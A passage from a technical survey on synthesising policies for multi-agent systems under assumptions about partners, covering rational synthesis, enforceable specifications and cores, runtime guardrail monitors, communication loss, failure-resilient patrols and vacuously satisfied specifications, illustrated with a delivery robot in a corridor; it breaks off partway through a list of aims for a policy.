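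A policy can also pass a test because the other agents have no rational response. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". With long-run average payoffs, some games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of them, the system always gets 0 but passes a test that requires more than 1, because there is no equilibrium in which to check its payoff. The result is vacuous, like the GR(1) guarantee of the robot that sits idle because a door is shut.

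In another of Brice's examples, the system uses unlimited memory to deliberately leave the other agent without a best response. It rewards the agent more the longer the agent waits before moving, provided it eventually moves. The agent can improve any response by waiting one step longer, so there is no best response to check, and the policy passes verification whatever payoff is required. For verification, Brice proposes checking the responses closest to being rational, which are the policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, for the smallest ε at which such policies exist. For long-run average payoffs, this check takes a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

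Synthesis is harder because the solver also has to find the policy. Brice lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can solve non-cooperative rational synthesis for long-run average payoffs when there are several other agents.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can learn the policies by trial and error. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) do this for tasks with a fixed maximum length. They turn each agent's temporal goal into an automaton that rewards the agent at the end of each run that meets the goal, and train all the agents together. They then freeze the policies and use new runs to estimate each agent's probability of success, with confidence intervals. They also search for the largest gain any agent could make by changing its policy alone, which they call exploitability.

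The search has a limited budget, so it can miss a profitable deviation. If training finds no equilibrium that meets the designer's threshold, one may still exist. The confidence intervals apply only to the frozen set of policies, so they don't cover a partner that learned its policy elsewhere.

### When the assumption is reasonable

Assuming rationality is most justified when the designer can tell the other agents what to expect. Fisman and colleagues give the example of a protocol published by a standards body such as the IEEE. Programmers who implement the standard expect to meet other programs that do the same, and if the standard is an equilibrium, they have no reason to depart from it. Because the standard is published, everyone also knows which equilibrium to expect. Computational complexity needn't be a deterrent either, since Kupferman and colleagues prove that for LTL goals both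 forms of rational synthesis are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary LTL synthesis.

The assumption is much harder to justify for a delivery robot that meets machines from unknown suppliers. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) observe in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that approaches based on rationality treat every agent's goals and rationality as common knowledge, and that rational synthesis also needs a way to communicate the proposed policies. They object that the guarantee may fail if another agent changes its behaviour, even if the new behaviour still satisfies that agent's own specification. For example, a supplier might update the other robot's software so that it still meets its specification by delivering every parcel, but no longer yields where it used to. A delivery robot that always goes would then get stuck.

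## Assuming only that the other agents keep to a specification

When a supplier updates the partner robot's software, the delivery robot's designer may no longer know how the partner drives, but can often still rely on its specification. The designer can then assume only that the partner's policy enforces this specification, meaning that the specification is satisfied whatever the other agents do. This assumption requires less knowledge than modelling the partner's exact policy and is less pessimistic than treating the partner as an all-out opponent. Synthesis then searches for a policy that succeeds with every partner that meets the assumption.

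The designer doesn't need to know why the partner keeps to its specification, or which equilibrium the partner expects. The partner may even learn from past meetings, since a learning rule is also a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far.

### Two rounds, three rounds or eventually

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the corridor and finds the other robot inside. Driving through the empty corridor takes two rounds, the detour takes four, and the parcel is due by the end of round 5. The other robot's specification is to clear the corridor by a certain time and then stay out. The delivery robot can take the detour at once, or it can wait beside the entrance, drive through if the corridor clears, and take the detour if it doesn't. The table shows the latest round in which the parcel can arrive:

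| Delivery robot's policy | Partner clears within two rounds | Within three rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait up to one round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait up to two rounds | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait up to three rounds | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Wait as long as necessary | 4 | 5 | No limit |

All five policies meet the deadline if the partner clears the corridor within two rounds. Four do if it may take three, and only two do if the only guarantee is that it clears the corridor eventually. The policy of waiting up to two rounds fails when the partner takes three, because the delivery robot gives up just before the corridor clears.

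*Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) states this trade-off in general terms. Allowing the other agents more policies may make a goal harder to enforce, leaving the agent with fewer policies that succeed, possibly none. In the corridor, no policy would meet the deadline with the "eventually" partner if the detour were closed.

If the robot must deliver by a deadline, assuming that its partner eventually leaves is no better here than assuming nothing, because the two policies that still succeed would also succeed against a partner that never leaves. The assumption helps only if the guarantee has no deadline either. A robot with no detour can then wait as long as necessary and be sure of delivering.

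The partner has to keep to its specification for the whole run. Suppose the other robot's software always clears the corridor within three rounds of starting. If somebody restarts the robot every two rounds, it may never clear the corridor.

### What a partner can enforce

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* requires that the partner be able to enforce the assumption made about it. "The other robot clears the corridor within two rounds" fails this requirement because the delivery robot could park across the exit. The set of permitted partners is then empty, so any delivery policy trivially succeeds with all of them. Adding "unless the delivery robot blocks the exit" makes the assumption enforceable.

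This also closes a loophole. A designer might ask the solver for a policy that satisfies "if the other robot clears the corridor within two rounds, the parcel arrives by round 5". The delivery robot could satisfy this without delivering the parcel, by blocking the exit so that the other robot can't clear the corridor in time. This is impossible if the other robot can guarantee clearing the corridor in time, whatever the delivery robot does.

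Even when a formula is enforceable, restricting the sequences of events is different from restricting the other agent's policies. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example that also works for the corridor. Suppose the formula is "if the delivery robot ever enters the corridor, the other robot is never in it". A sequence in which the other robot drives through and the delivery robot never enters satisfies this formula. But the other robot can't foresee whether the delivery robot will enter later, so it can only be sure of satisfying the formula by staying out forever. A designer can therefore count on the other robot staying out if the assumption restricts its policies, but not if it restricts only the sequences.

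The choice affects which delivery policies count as correct. Suppose the goal is that the other robot never enters the corridor. If the other robot enforces the formula, every delivery policy achieves this goal. But under the implication "if the formula is true, the goal is true", any policy that keeps the delivery robot out of the corridor counts as incorrect, while a policy that sends it in for no reason counts as correct.

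*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* proves that the two versions of the problem are solvable in the same cases, and that every policy satisfying the implication also works with every permitted partner. A designer can therefore use the implication to find a policy, but shouldn't use it to reject an existing one, which may work with every permitted partner without satisfying the implication.

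### From several specifications to one game

*LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several partners. A single agent with a goal φ₀ ascribes a specification φᵢ to each partner i and φ_w to the world, which is everything that isn't an agent. It assumes that the world enforces φ_w whatever the agents do, and that each partner enforces its own specification in any such world, whatever the other agents do. The partners share the agent's model of the world but make no assumptions about each other or about the agent.

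The resulting guarantee covers every combination of permitted policies, including combinations that partners have agreed on among themselves. However, each partner must be able to meet its specification without help. In the file-sharing network, for example, the specification "this partner gets infinitely many downloads" would leave no permitted policies.

The method first replaces the sets of policies with sets of event sequences. For a property P and an agent i, the core of P contains every sequence that could occur when i uses a policy that enforces P. A sequence is in the core if it satisfies P and, at every point in the sequence, i still has a policy that enforces P from there.

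Suppose the other robot needs two rounds to drive out of the corridor but stands still in round 1, and a member of staff carries it out in round 2. This sequence satisfies the specification "clear within two rounds", but it is not in the core, because after round 1 the robot could no longer meet the specification without help.

With cores, the whole problem becomes one property for the agent to enforce:

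(Ψ_w ∧ Ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ Ψ_N) → φ₀

where Ψ_w = core_w(φ_w) and Ψᵢ = core_i(Ψ_w → φᵢ)

This pools the sequences from all the permitted policies without recording which policy each came from. Aminof and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that this information isn't needed. It isn't needed because if the agent's policy can produce a sequence, and some permitted combination of partners can too, then that sequence is exactly what happens when they interact. Checking the sequences one at a time therefore covers every possible interaction.

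Next, the method turns each formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads a sequence round by round and tracks whether the sequence satisfies the formula. To compute a core, the method solves a game from each of the automaton's states to see whether the agent can still enforce the property from there. If the agent can't, the method redirects all transitions out of that state to a dead end that rejects the sequence. This hardly enlarges the automaton. The method then multiplies the automata together to get one automaton for the whole property.

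The last step is an ordinary two-player game on that automaton, with all the partners and the world merged into a single opponent. The opponent may make any move, but the agent wins if the play leaves the permitted sequences, because the left side of the implication is then false. Merging the partners doesn't change the answer, because the agent's policy must already succeed against every combination of their policies.

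Aminof and colleagues prove that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so giving each partner its own specification doesn't put it in a harder class than ordinary LTL synthesis. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, and no algorithm can avoid this. The computation can still grow quickly in practice, since the product of five automata with 20 states each can have 3.2 million states. The paper describes the method as implementable but includes no experiments.

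### Partners with assumptions of their own

The 2026 paper replaces the single agent's view with that of a manager, who gives several agents their tasks but doesn't fully control them. The manager describes the policies each agent might use with two kinds of expression:

- Enforceᵥ(φ) is the set of agent v's policies that make φ true whatever the others do.
- Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of v's policies that make φ true provided that every other agent uses a policy from the set that Θ lists for it.

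The entries in Θ are themselves expressions of these two kinds, so the manager can nest assumptions. This makes it possible to describe a partner in the file-sharing network that wants downloads:

Enforce₂(agent 2 gets infinitely many downloads, Enforce₁(agent 1 plays tit for tat))

Agent 1 can then guarantee its own downloads by playing tit for tat, as in rational synthesis. The argument relies on the partner expecting tit for tat, but it doesn't require an equilibrium.

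Assumptions may also be circular, with agent 1 assuming something about agent 2 while agent 2 assumes something about agent 1. Either may be wrong, and a third agent may hold a different view of both. But an expression can't appear inside its own assumption, so the manager can't write that both agents know each other's full specifications.

Aminof and colleagues explain why they exclude this. Suppose two robots at opposite ends of a corridor each want to get through, and neither can guarantee it if the other may do anything. The first round of the calculation allows both robots every policy and finds no successful policy for either. In the second round, the set of policies the other robot might follow is therefore empty, so every policy counts as successful. The calculation then alternates between these two results forever. Some other pairs of specifications have several stable solutions,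 and the agents would need a way to agree on one, as they would with several Nash equilibria.

In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) find a single largest solution by requiring only that each agent use a best-effort policy. A policy is best-effort if no other policy succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more.

The manager can also set the order of moves. The agents form fixed groups, which take turns in the same order every round, and agents within a group choose at the same time. If the robot that must leave through one of two doors is in the same group as its opponent, it can't guarantee anything, because policies in this framework don't randomise and so it can't use the coin toss that gave it a probability of one half. Synthesis is still 2EXPTIME-complete for a fixed number of agents, despite the extra freedom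 in specifying them.

### Checking the whole system

The manager may need to know whether the agents together meet a requirement, such as delivering every parcel on time, without being able to inspect their policies, some of which might be neural networks. The 2026 method builds an automaton for each agent that accepts the sequences its permitted policies could produce. It then searches for a sequence that all the automata accept but that violates the requirement.

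Suppose the delivery robot's specification is to deliver by round 5, assuming that the other robot clears the corridor within two rounds, but the other robot's specification allows three. Each robot can meet its own specification, but the delivery robot may use any policy in the table above, including waiting up to two rounds and then taking the detour. If the other robot takes three rounds, that policy delivers the parcel in round 6, and the check would find this case. The manager could then tell the delivery robot's designer to assume three rounds, which rules out that policy.

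The check passes automatically if some agent has no permitted policies, because there are no sequences to examine. This can easily happen by accident. In an example by De Giacomo and colleagues, a traveller wants approval for an expense claim, which can go to either a manager or an expense handler. The traveller assumes that the manager denies everything, and that the handler approves well-documented claims and returns poorly documented ones for resubmission. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can guarantee approval by always choosing the handler.

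However, their process description allows the documentation to be poor every time, in which case the claim goes back and forth for ever. The guarantee therefore also needs the assumption that the documentation is eventually good. Without this assumption, the traveller has no successful policy, so any check of the whole process would pass. The manager should confirm that every agent's specification is realisable before trusting the check.

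### Finding which agent broke its specification

Aminof and colleagues use the same automata to build a monitor for each agent, which they call a guardrail. It reads the record of completed rounds and raises an alarm as soon as none of the agent's permitted policies could have produced that record. The agent's last move caused the violation, because one round earlier at least one permitted policy still matched the record. Building the monitor can take doubly exponential time, but De Giacomo and colleagues show that running it takes time proportional to the length of the record.

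In the corridor, the monitor can report a violation before the deadline passes. If the other robot needs two rounds to drive out and stands still in round 1, it has already broken the two-round specification, and the monitor reports this after round 1. If the delivery robot blocks the exit first, the monitor doesn't report a violation, because the other robot's specification makes an exception for that.

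If the specification requires only that the other robot eventually leave the corridor, the monitor never raises an alarm, because however long the robot has stayed, some permitted policy would have it leave in the next round. A designer who wants to detect violations has to specify a time limit, even if the delivery robot's own guarantee doesn't need one.

Breaking a specification is also different from causing a bad outcome. When the delivery robot waits two rounds and the other robot takes three, the parcel is late but neither monitor raises an alarm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead bases responsibility on how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. By that test both robots contributed, since the parcel would have arrived on time if the other robot had left a round earlier or the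 delivery robot had waited a round longer. A manager who relied on the monitors alone would miss the mistake, which was giving the two robots incompatible specifications.

### Partners with limited memory

Sometimes the designer has no specification for the partner. Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2021), in *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory*, instead limit how complicated the partner's behaviour can be, a restriction introduced by Kupferman, Lustig, Vardi and Yannakakis. They assume that the partner is a machine with at most k internal states. It changes state in response to the robot's actions, and its state determines its next action.

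In the paper's example, a robot has to avoid a human and also stay at one of three charging stations for two consecutive steps. This is impossible against an unrestricted human, who can always move into the robot's lane. A human with three states can block at most two of the stations, so the robot can find the free one, but a human with four states can block all three.

The robot's policy works through the possible machines one by one. It acts as if the current candidate were correct until the human does something that contradicts it, then moves on to the next. This can take a very long time because there are so many candidates. If the robot and the human each have three possible actions, there are 531,441 ways to define a three-state machine and about 1.4 billion ways to define a four-state one. Raju and colleagues leave faster adaptation to future work.

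The method also requires exploring to be safe, meaning that no early move can make success impossible later. Checking this is co-NP-complete, so it is a reasonable task for modern logic solvers. If exploring may be unsafe, the robot has to plan which experiments to risk. Raju and colleagues prove that this general problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of states, and the best known algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

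A memory limit can strengthen a weak specification. If the delivery robot just waits, a three-state partner has visited every state it will ever reach by the end of round 3. So if the partner eventually leaves the corridor, and leaving is a single action, it must leave within three rounds. This moves the delivery robot from the last column of the table to the one before it, where four policies meet the deadline instead of two. A memory limit alone doesn't make a partner helpful, though, because a robot that always stays in the corridor needs only one state.

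### Making the assumption true by law

The building's operator could also ban robots from staying in the corridor for more than two rounds. Researchers call such a rule a social law. It restricts every agent's actions so that the agents don't get in each other's way. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 1992 for settings without chance. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends it to stochastic games and measures how much of its reward each agent keeps under such a law.

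The measure starts from the reward Eᵢ that agent i would expect if it planned optimally while all the others followed a default policy, such as standing still. The system is α-robust if, when every agent plans this way and they all act together, each agent i still gets at least α · Eᵢ.

Fernandez and colleagues illustrate this with two agents at opposite corners of a 2×2 grid. Each earns 1 for reaching the other's corner and 0 if they collide. With no law, neither agent can guarantee more than 0. If a law allows only clockwise moves, both are sure to earn 1.

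The law with the highest α is not always the best. For example, a strict speed limit might have α = 1 and Eᵢ = 6, which guarantees 6, while a looser limit with α = 0.7 and Eᵢ = 10 guarantees 7.

To compute α, the method first solves each agent's planning problem and lists all its optimal actions in every state. For each agent, it then solves a second MDP in which all the agents together pick the combination of those actions that is worst for that agent. α is the lowest ratio of this worst-case reward to Eᵢ across all agents.

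In tests on longer grids, α was low for two agents that had to swap corners, because each had many equally good routes and some combinations led to collisions. A law that made them move clockwise and change lanes as late as possible raised α to 1 when moves always succeeded. When moves could fail, α stayed below 1 in every scenario.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested a law that forced agents to move slowly, which made their moves reliable but raised the cost of each move. When fast moves succeeded with probability 0.6 or 0.8, this law improved the guarantee for agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. For agents swapping corners under the clockwise law, it improved the guarantee on small grids but weakened it on larger ones.

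These guarantees hold only if every agent obeys the law and plans as if it were alone, so they don't cover an agent that takes the others into account. Fernandez and colleagues contrast social laws with social norms, for which earlier researchers measured how many agents can disobey before the system stops working.

### Rules that stay fixed

All these methods allow the partner's policy to vary, but they keep most of the rules of interaction fixed:

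| | Order of moves | What the agents see | Policies may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminof and colleagues, 2025 | All agents at once, then the world | Every earlier move | No |
| Aminof and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed groups in a fixed order | Every earlier move | No |
| Raju and colleagues | Two players take turns | Every earlier move, though the partner's memory is limited | No |
| Fernandez and colleagues | All agents at once | The whole state | Yes |

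The number of agents and what each of them controls are also fixed. If any of these rules changes, the policy may fail even though the other robot keeps to its specification. For example, suppose the other robot leaves the corridor in round 2, but a faulty sensor keeps reporting that the corridor is occupied. A delivery robot that waits as long as necessary will then never deliver its parcel.

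## Losing team members, messages or a shared model

The delivery robot with the faulty sensor lacked only one piece of information, whether the corridor was empty. A team of robots needs far more when a solver computes one joint policy for all of them, because that policy takes the state of the whole team and returns an action for every member. The robots therefore have to know each other's states at every step. If the policy randomises, they also have to agree on the outcome of each draw.

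The traffic light in the corridor game makes such a draw when it picks which robot goes. If the light breaks and each robot tosses its own coin, each still goes with probability 1/2, but the two choices are now independent, so exactly one robot goes only half the time.

### Acting on imagined teammates

Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, worked out what robots can do when messages stop. Each robot still has the joint policy, a model of how its teammates move, and their last reported states. It uses these for what Karabag and colleagues call imaginary play, and repeats three steps:

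1. It samples a state that each teammate might be in by now.
2. It enters these imagined states and its own real state into the joint policy, and draws a joint action.
3. It carries out its own part of that action and uses the other parts to move its imagined teammates.

When contact returns, the robots replace the imagined states with the real ones.

If messages never arrive at all, each robot's path has the same probabilities as it would have had with messages, but the paths of different robots become independent. The damage therefore depends on how strongly the paths were linked in the first place. Karabag and colleagues measure this by total correlation:

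C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_N) − H(X)

Here Xᵢ is the path of robot i, X is the paths of all N robots together, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability equal to −Σ P ln P over the possible outcomes. With the traffic light, each robot's choice has entropy ln 2. The pair of choices also has entropy ln 2, because only two combinations can occur. So C is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one robot always goes and the other always yields, C is 0 and the robots lose nothing when the light breaks.

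Let v be the probability that the team reaches its goal safely with full communication. If messages stop, this probability is still at least

v − √(1 − e^(−C))

The proof compares the distribution of the team's paths with and without messages. C equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, and a known inequality converts it into a limit on how far any event's probability can change. The bound is loose, since for the traffic light it guarantees a probability of only 0.29 when the actual probability is 0.5. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires C to be no more than about 0.0025.

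The bound holds no matter when the messages stop, even if that time depends on the robots' positions, as when a mountain blocks the signal. If messages instead fail independently at each step with probability q, qC replaces C in the bound.

### Choosing a route that needs fewer messages

The same measure can guide synthesis. In the main example, two robots must reach their targets through one of two valleys without getting too close to each other. The lower valley is shorter, but the robots must take turns if both use it. The upper valley passes a lake that a robot might slip into.

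The solver maximises the probability of success minus two penalties, a small one for long journeys and one for total correlation. Its variables are the expected number of times the team takes each joint action in each joint state. The probability of success and the journey penalty are linear in these variables. The penalty for total correlation is harder to handle, partly because the entropy of a single robot's path has no simple formula, so the solver uses an upper bound. The problem is still not convex, so the solver repeatedly replaces the non-convex part with a linear approximation and solves the resulting convex problem. The solution it reaches may be only locally optimal.

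| Policy | Success with messages | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores possible loss of messages | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Penalises total correlation | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first policy sends both robots through the lower valley, and the second sends one through each valley. The second policy scores 0.02 lower when the radio works and 0.15 higher when it doesn't, so it is better if the radio is down for the whole journey in more than about 12% of runs. It is unclear how much the total correlation fell, because the abstract of *Planning Not to Talk* gives the new value as one fifth of the original and the results section gives it as about a thousandth.

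Karabag and colleagues still assume a fixed team whose members all have the same joint policy and correct models of each other. They also assume that all the robots lose contact at the same moment and know that they have, and that no robot's action affects the outcome of another robot's action. The last assumption fails when a robot can get stuck behind a teammate, because the teammates it imagines can't block its way.

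### When only some robots can talk

Limited bandwidth may allow only some robots to communicate. In *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025) let only K of N robots exchange their exact states at each step. All the robots always share some public information, such as which region each one is in, and a communication policy uses this information to choose the K robots. Those robots then choose their actions together, while the rest rely on imaginary play.

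The solver first computes the highest probability of success with unlimited communication. It then looks for a pair of policies, one for actions and one for communication, that keeps this probability and needs as little information as possible beyond what the K robots exchange. The amount of extra information replaces C in the bound, so a pair that needs none has the same probability of success under the restriction. With K = 0, this amount is the total correlation.

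Soudijani and Dimitrova tested this on four small maps with three robots, two of which could talk at a time. On three of the maps, the solver found a pair of policies with zero cost. On one of these, an intersection, minimising total correlation (C) alone gives a policy with C = 0.591 that at one point needs all three robots to coordinate. Their policy has a higher total correlation, 0.693, but never needs more than two robots to talk at once. For a limit of this kind, which robots depend on each other matters more than how strongly they do.

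On the fourth map, moves were unreliable and all three robots had to coordinate at a crowded junction. The best probability of success with full communication was 0.958, and no pair of policies achieved it at zero cost. After the designers lowered the requirement to 0.92, the solver found a pair that met it at zero cost.

Running times ranged from a few minutes to three hours, which is long for three robots. K stays constant, and both policies depend only on the current state, although a communication policy with memory can do better. The designer must also decide what information is public, and that information must always arrive. The model therefore excludes complete radio failure and delayed or garbled messages.

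Sometimes the designer knows how likely contact is in each place. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, include these probabilities in the model and compute an optimal policy, which can send a robot somewhere because it will regain contact there. In one example, aircraft and boats move patients from aid stations to hospitals. The table shows the best expected reward:

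| Steps available | No contact | Occasional contact | Full contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Messages hardly matter with six steps, but with seven, occasional contact nearly doubles the reward, to 96% of what full contact would achieve. At eight steps the solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory. The problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The method also needs the right probabilities of contact, and a new source of interference would change them.

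### Robots that have seen different things

Lost messages also leave robots with different evidence. If each robot computes the best joint action from its own observations and carries out its part, the team may combine parts of "two incompatible plans" (*Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, 2024).

Agents can also agree on a plan that is worse than the one they would choose if they shared their observations. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives an example in which two robots look for fires on a 2×2 grid. Both start in the top left cell, and each has one unshared reading that suggests the cell to the right is empty. Given only its own reading, each robot still finds that cell the most uncertain, so both decide to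 go right. Given both readings, the cell below is more uncertain, and both should go down.

In this method, each robot lists the observations its teammate might have made and works out the best joint action for each. This gives the probability that a particular joint action is best given everything the team has seen. The robot then simulates its teammate's version of the calculation to find the probability that they will choose the same action. If no action is likely enough to be best, the robot asks for data. In the example, both robots correctly chose to go down without exchanging their readings.

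The robots must start from the same beliefs and use the same models of movement and sensing. The method is for two robots, and the number of cases to check grows with every observation they haven't shared.

### Correct policies that don't fit together

Vehicles from different manufacturers may not share a model. *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, 2023) studies vehicles that solve the same model with different values for an uncertain probability. In its main example, two cars approach a pedestrian crossing, one behind the other. At each step, a pedestrian moves on or off the crossing with probability p. Each car can go or stop, and the aim is for both to get through without hitting the pedestrian or each other.

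Each car estimates p and computes the best joint policy for both cars. It then carries out its own part, assuming the other car has the same estimate. Just before the crossing, the best action switches from going to stopping when p passes 0.5.

Suppose the front car estimates p at 0.6 and the back car estimates it at 0.4. The front car stops, but the back car expects it to drive on and may run into it. Each car's policy is optimal in its own model, so checking either policy in that model would reveal no fault. Carr and colleagues connect this kind of assumption with real accidents in which human drivers, seeing an empty road, hit autonomous cars that had braked.

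To measure the effect, they set the true p to 0.75 and drew 100 pairs of estimates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each pair, they synthesised both policies, combined the front car's part of one with the back car's part of the other, and used a model checker to compute the probability of success with the true p. The results fell into four regions, depending on which side of 0.5 each estimate was, and there were three levels of success across these regions. Success was most likely when both estimates were on the same side of 0.5 as the true value.

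The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Both cars could estimate p at 0.95 instead of 0.75 and behave just as well, but if one estimates 0.49 and the other 0.51, their policies don't match. The harm also depends on which car goes. If the front car goes and the back car waits, they don't collide with each other, although the front car takes a greater risk with the pedestrian.

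Checking a combination of policies takes much less time than computing them. In a larger example, three cars crossed a city while avoiding roadworks whose location they were unsure of. The model had 187,522 states, and synthesis took 5,104 seconds on average, compared with 100 for verification, so a designer can check many possible disagreements once the policies have been computed. The analysis still assumes that the cars share a goal and disagree only about parameters. It also requires the true parameter values, so a designer who doesn't know them has to repeat it for each plausible set.

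### Patrols that survive a breakdown

Suppose two robots patrol a ring of 20 sites and move one site per step. If they go round in the same direction, half a lap apart, a robot reaches each site every 10 steps. If one fails, the other still reaches each site every 20 steps.

The designer could instead give each robot its own half of the ring. A robot that drives back and forth along ten sites returns to each end every 18 steps, so this plan is worse for the end sites even when both robots work. If one robot fails, its half of the ring gets no further visits.

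The shared lap degrades more gradually with more robots. With four evenly spaced robots, one reaches each site every 5 steps. After one failure, the longest gap between visits is 10 steps, and after two it is 15 if the failed robots were neighbours.

On other maps the best plan is less obvious. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Resilient Strategies for Infinite-Horizon Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, compute patrol policies for any map and a chosen number of failures. They assume that nobody notices a failure, so the other robots can't respond to it. They measure the longest expected wait for a visit by a working robot, counted from the first step after the previous visit. On the ring, this wait is 9 steps with both robots and 19 with one.

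If two robots divide a line of five sites between them, the longest wait for a visit is 3, but it becomes infinite if one robot fails. If both instead follow the same eight-step loop from opposite ends of the line, the longest wait is also 3 and rises only to 7 after one fails. No pair of fixed routes has a longest wait below 3 when both robots work.

Randomising does better as long as nothing fails. Two robots that randomise independently reduce the longest expected wait to about 2.41. If they can coordinate, it falls to 2, because a single random draw sometimes decides both robots' moves. The most efficient patrol therefore needs both robots and the communication between them to work.

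The solver minimises the wait with no failures plus a weight α times the wait after one failure. It starts from random policies, computes the expected waits by solving linear equations, and adjusts all the robots' policies together by gradient descent. For coordinated robots on the five-site line, it found these trade-offs:

| Weight α | Longest expected wait, both working | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
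| 0 | 2.00 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 8.43 |
| 0.5 | 3.11 | 6.79 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 6.58 |

Even the smallest weight on resilience raises the normal wait by about half, which is most of the total increase. The increase also depends on the map. On one irregular grid of 16 sites, a policy that survives a failure raised the normal wait only from 10.86 to 11.00. On another, it raised the wait from 11.00 to 13.60, and the solver needed over three hours.

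The map, the size of the team and the number of failures are all fixed in advance. Klaška and colleagues model a failed robot as one that keeps moving but whose visits no longer count. Whether the failed robot keeps moving makes no difference to the other robot if both follow fixed loops and can pass each other. But a robot that breaks down in a narrow passage may block it, and one that switches off can't take part in joint random draws. The model also leaves out faulty robots that disrupt the others, which an immune equilibrium would have to tolerate.

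A team that can detect a failure can make a new plan. In a simulation in *UMBRELLA* (2026), a team filming animals lost a ground robot after 40 seconds and a drone after 70. It reassigned their tasks and finished everything by 151 seconds. But a centrally planned patrol has to recompute its routes after any change to keep its performance guarantee, according to *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025).

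### Teams whose membership changes

Robots may also join or leave a team on purpose. Researchers model this with an open Dec-POMDP, in which cooperating agents each observe only part of the environment and the set of active agents can change during a run. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses a version in which the designer lists every agent that might take part and the groups that may be active together, which can number up to 1,023 for ten robots. The model still doesn't cover a robot missing from the list, such as a contractor's, and teams with unknown partners need the tests described in a later section.

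The agents on the list must also keep their abilities. *TANDEM* (2026) handles agents and tasks that come and go, but leaves to future work changes in an agent's abilities, such as when a robot's gripper breaks but the robot stays in the team.

Some methods also make an assumption about why agents leave. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that arrivals and departures don't depend on the agents' policies or on changes in the state. This is reasonable if staff swap robots on a rota, but false if robots leave when their batteries run low, because a policy that sends them on longer routes will make them leave sooner.

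## Keeping a policy useful after an assumption is violated

Even carefully relaxed assumptions may still be violated. For example, a wheel may slip, a partner may break its specification, or two requests may arrive at once. An ordinary synthesised policy may then take arbitrary actions or stop acting.

The cause is that the specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", which is true whenever an assumption is false, as with the robot that could sit idle because a door stayed shut. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, gives the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once. If a 101st aircraft arrives, the system may stop serving any aircraft at all. Ignoring the extra aircraft or responding a little late would be far better, but all these responses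 are equally correct under the specification. A solver that looks for a small circuit may even be more likely to produce the shutdown.

A policy may also cause the violation itself. Bloem and colleagues show this with a system that receives requests r and gives grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

X means "in the next step", and ¬r W g means that no request arrives before the next grant. The formula assumes that requests keep coming and that the environment doesn't repeat a request before the system has granted it. If both assumptions hold, the system must grant every request in the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after the first request the environment violates the second assumption if it sends another request and the first if it never does.

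GR(1) solvers partly close this loophole by rejecting any policy that breaks a rule about the system's individual moves before the environment has broken a rule about its own moves. This excludes the policy of never granting. But if the designer relaxes "grant in the next step" to "grant eventually", that policy is allowed again, because it doesn't break the guarantee at any particular step.

### Four aims for a policy

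Bloem and colleagues compare methods by how they score the four possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Preferring guarantees | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Violated | Satisfied | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Violated | Violated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfied | Violated | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under plain implication, a policy that can't meet its guarantees can raise its score from 0 to 1 by making the assumptions fail too. Under the cooperative scores, doing this gives the policy its lowest possible score.

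They propose four aims for a synthesised policy:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** meet the guarantees as well as possible even when it doesn't.
- **Never give up:** if no policy can be sure of meeting the guarantees, still try, because the environment may not do its worst.
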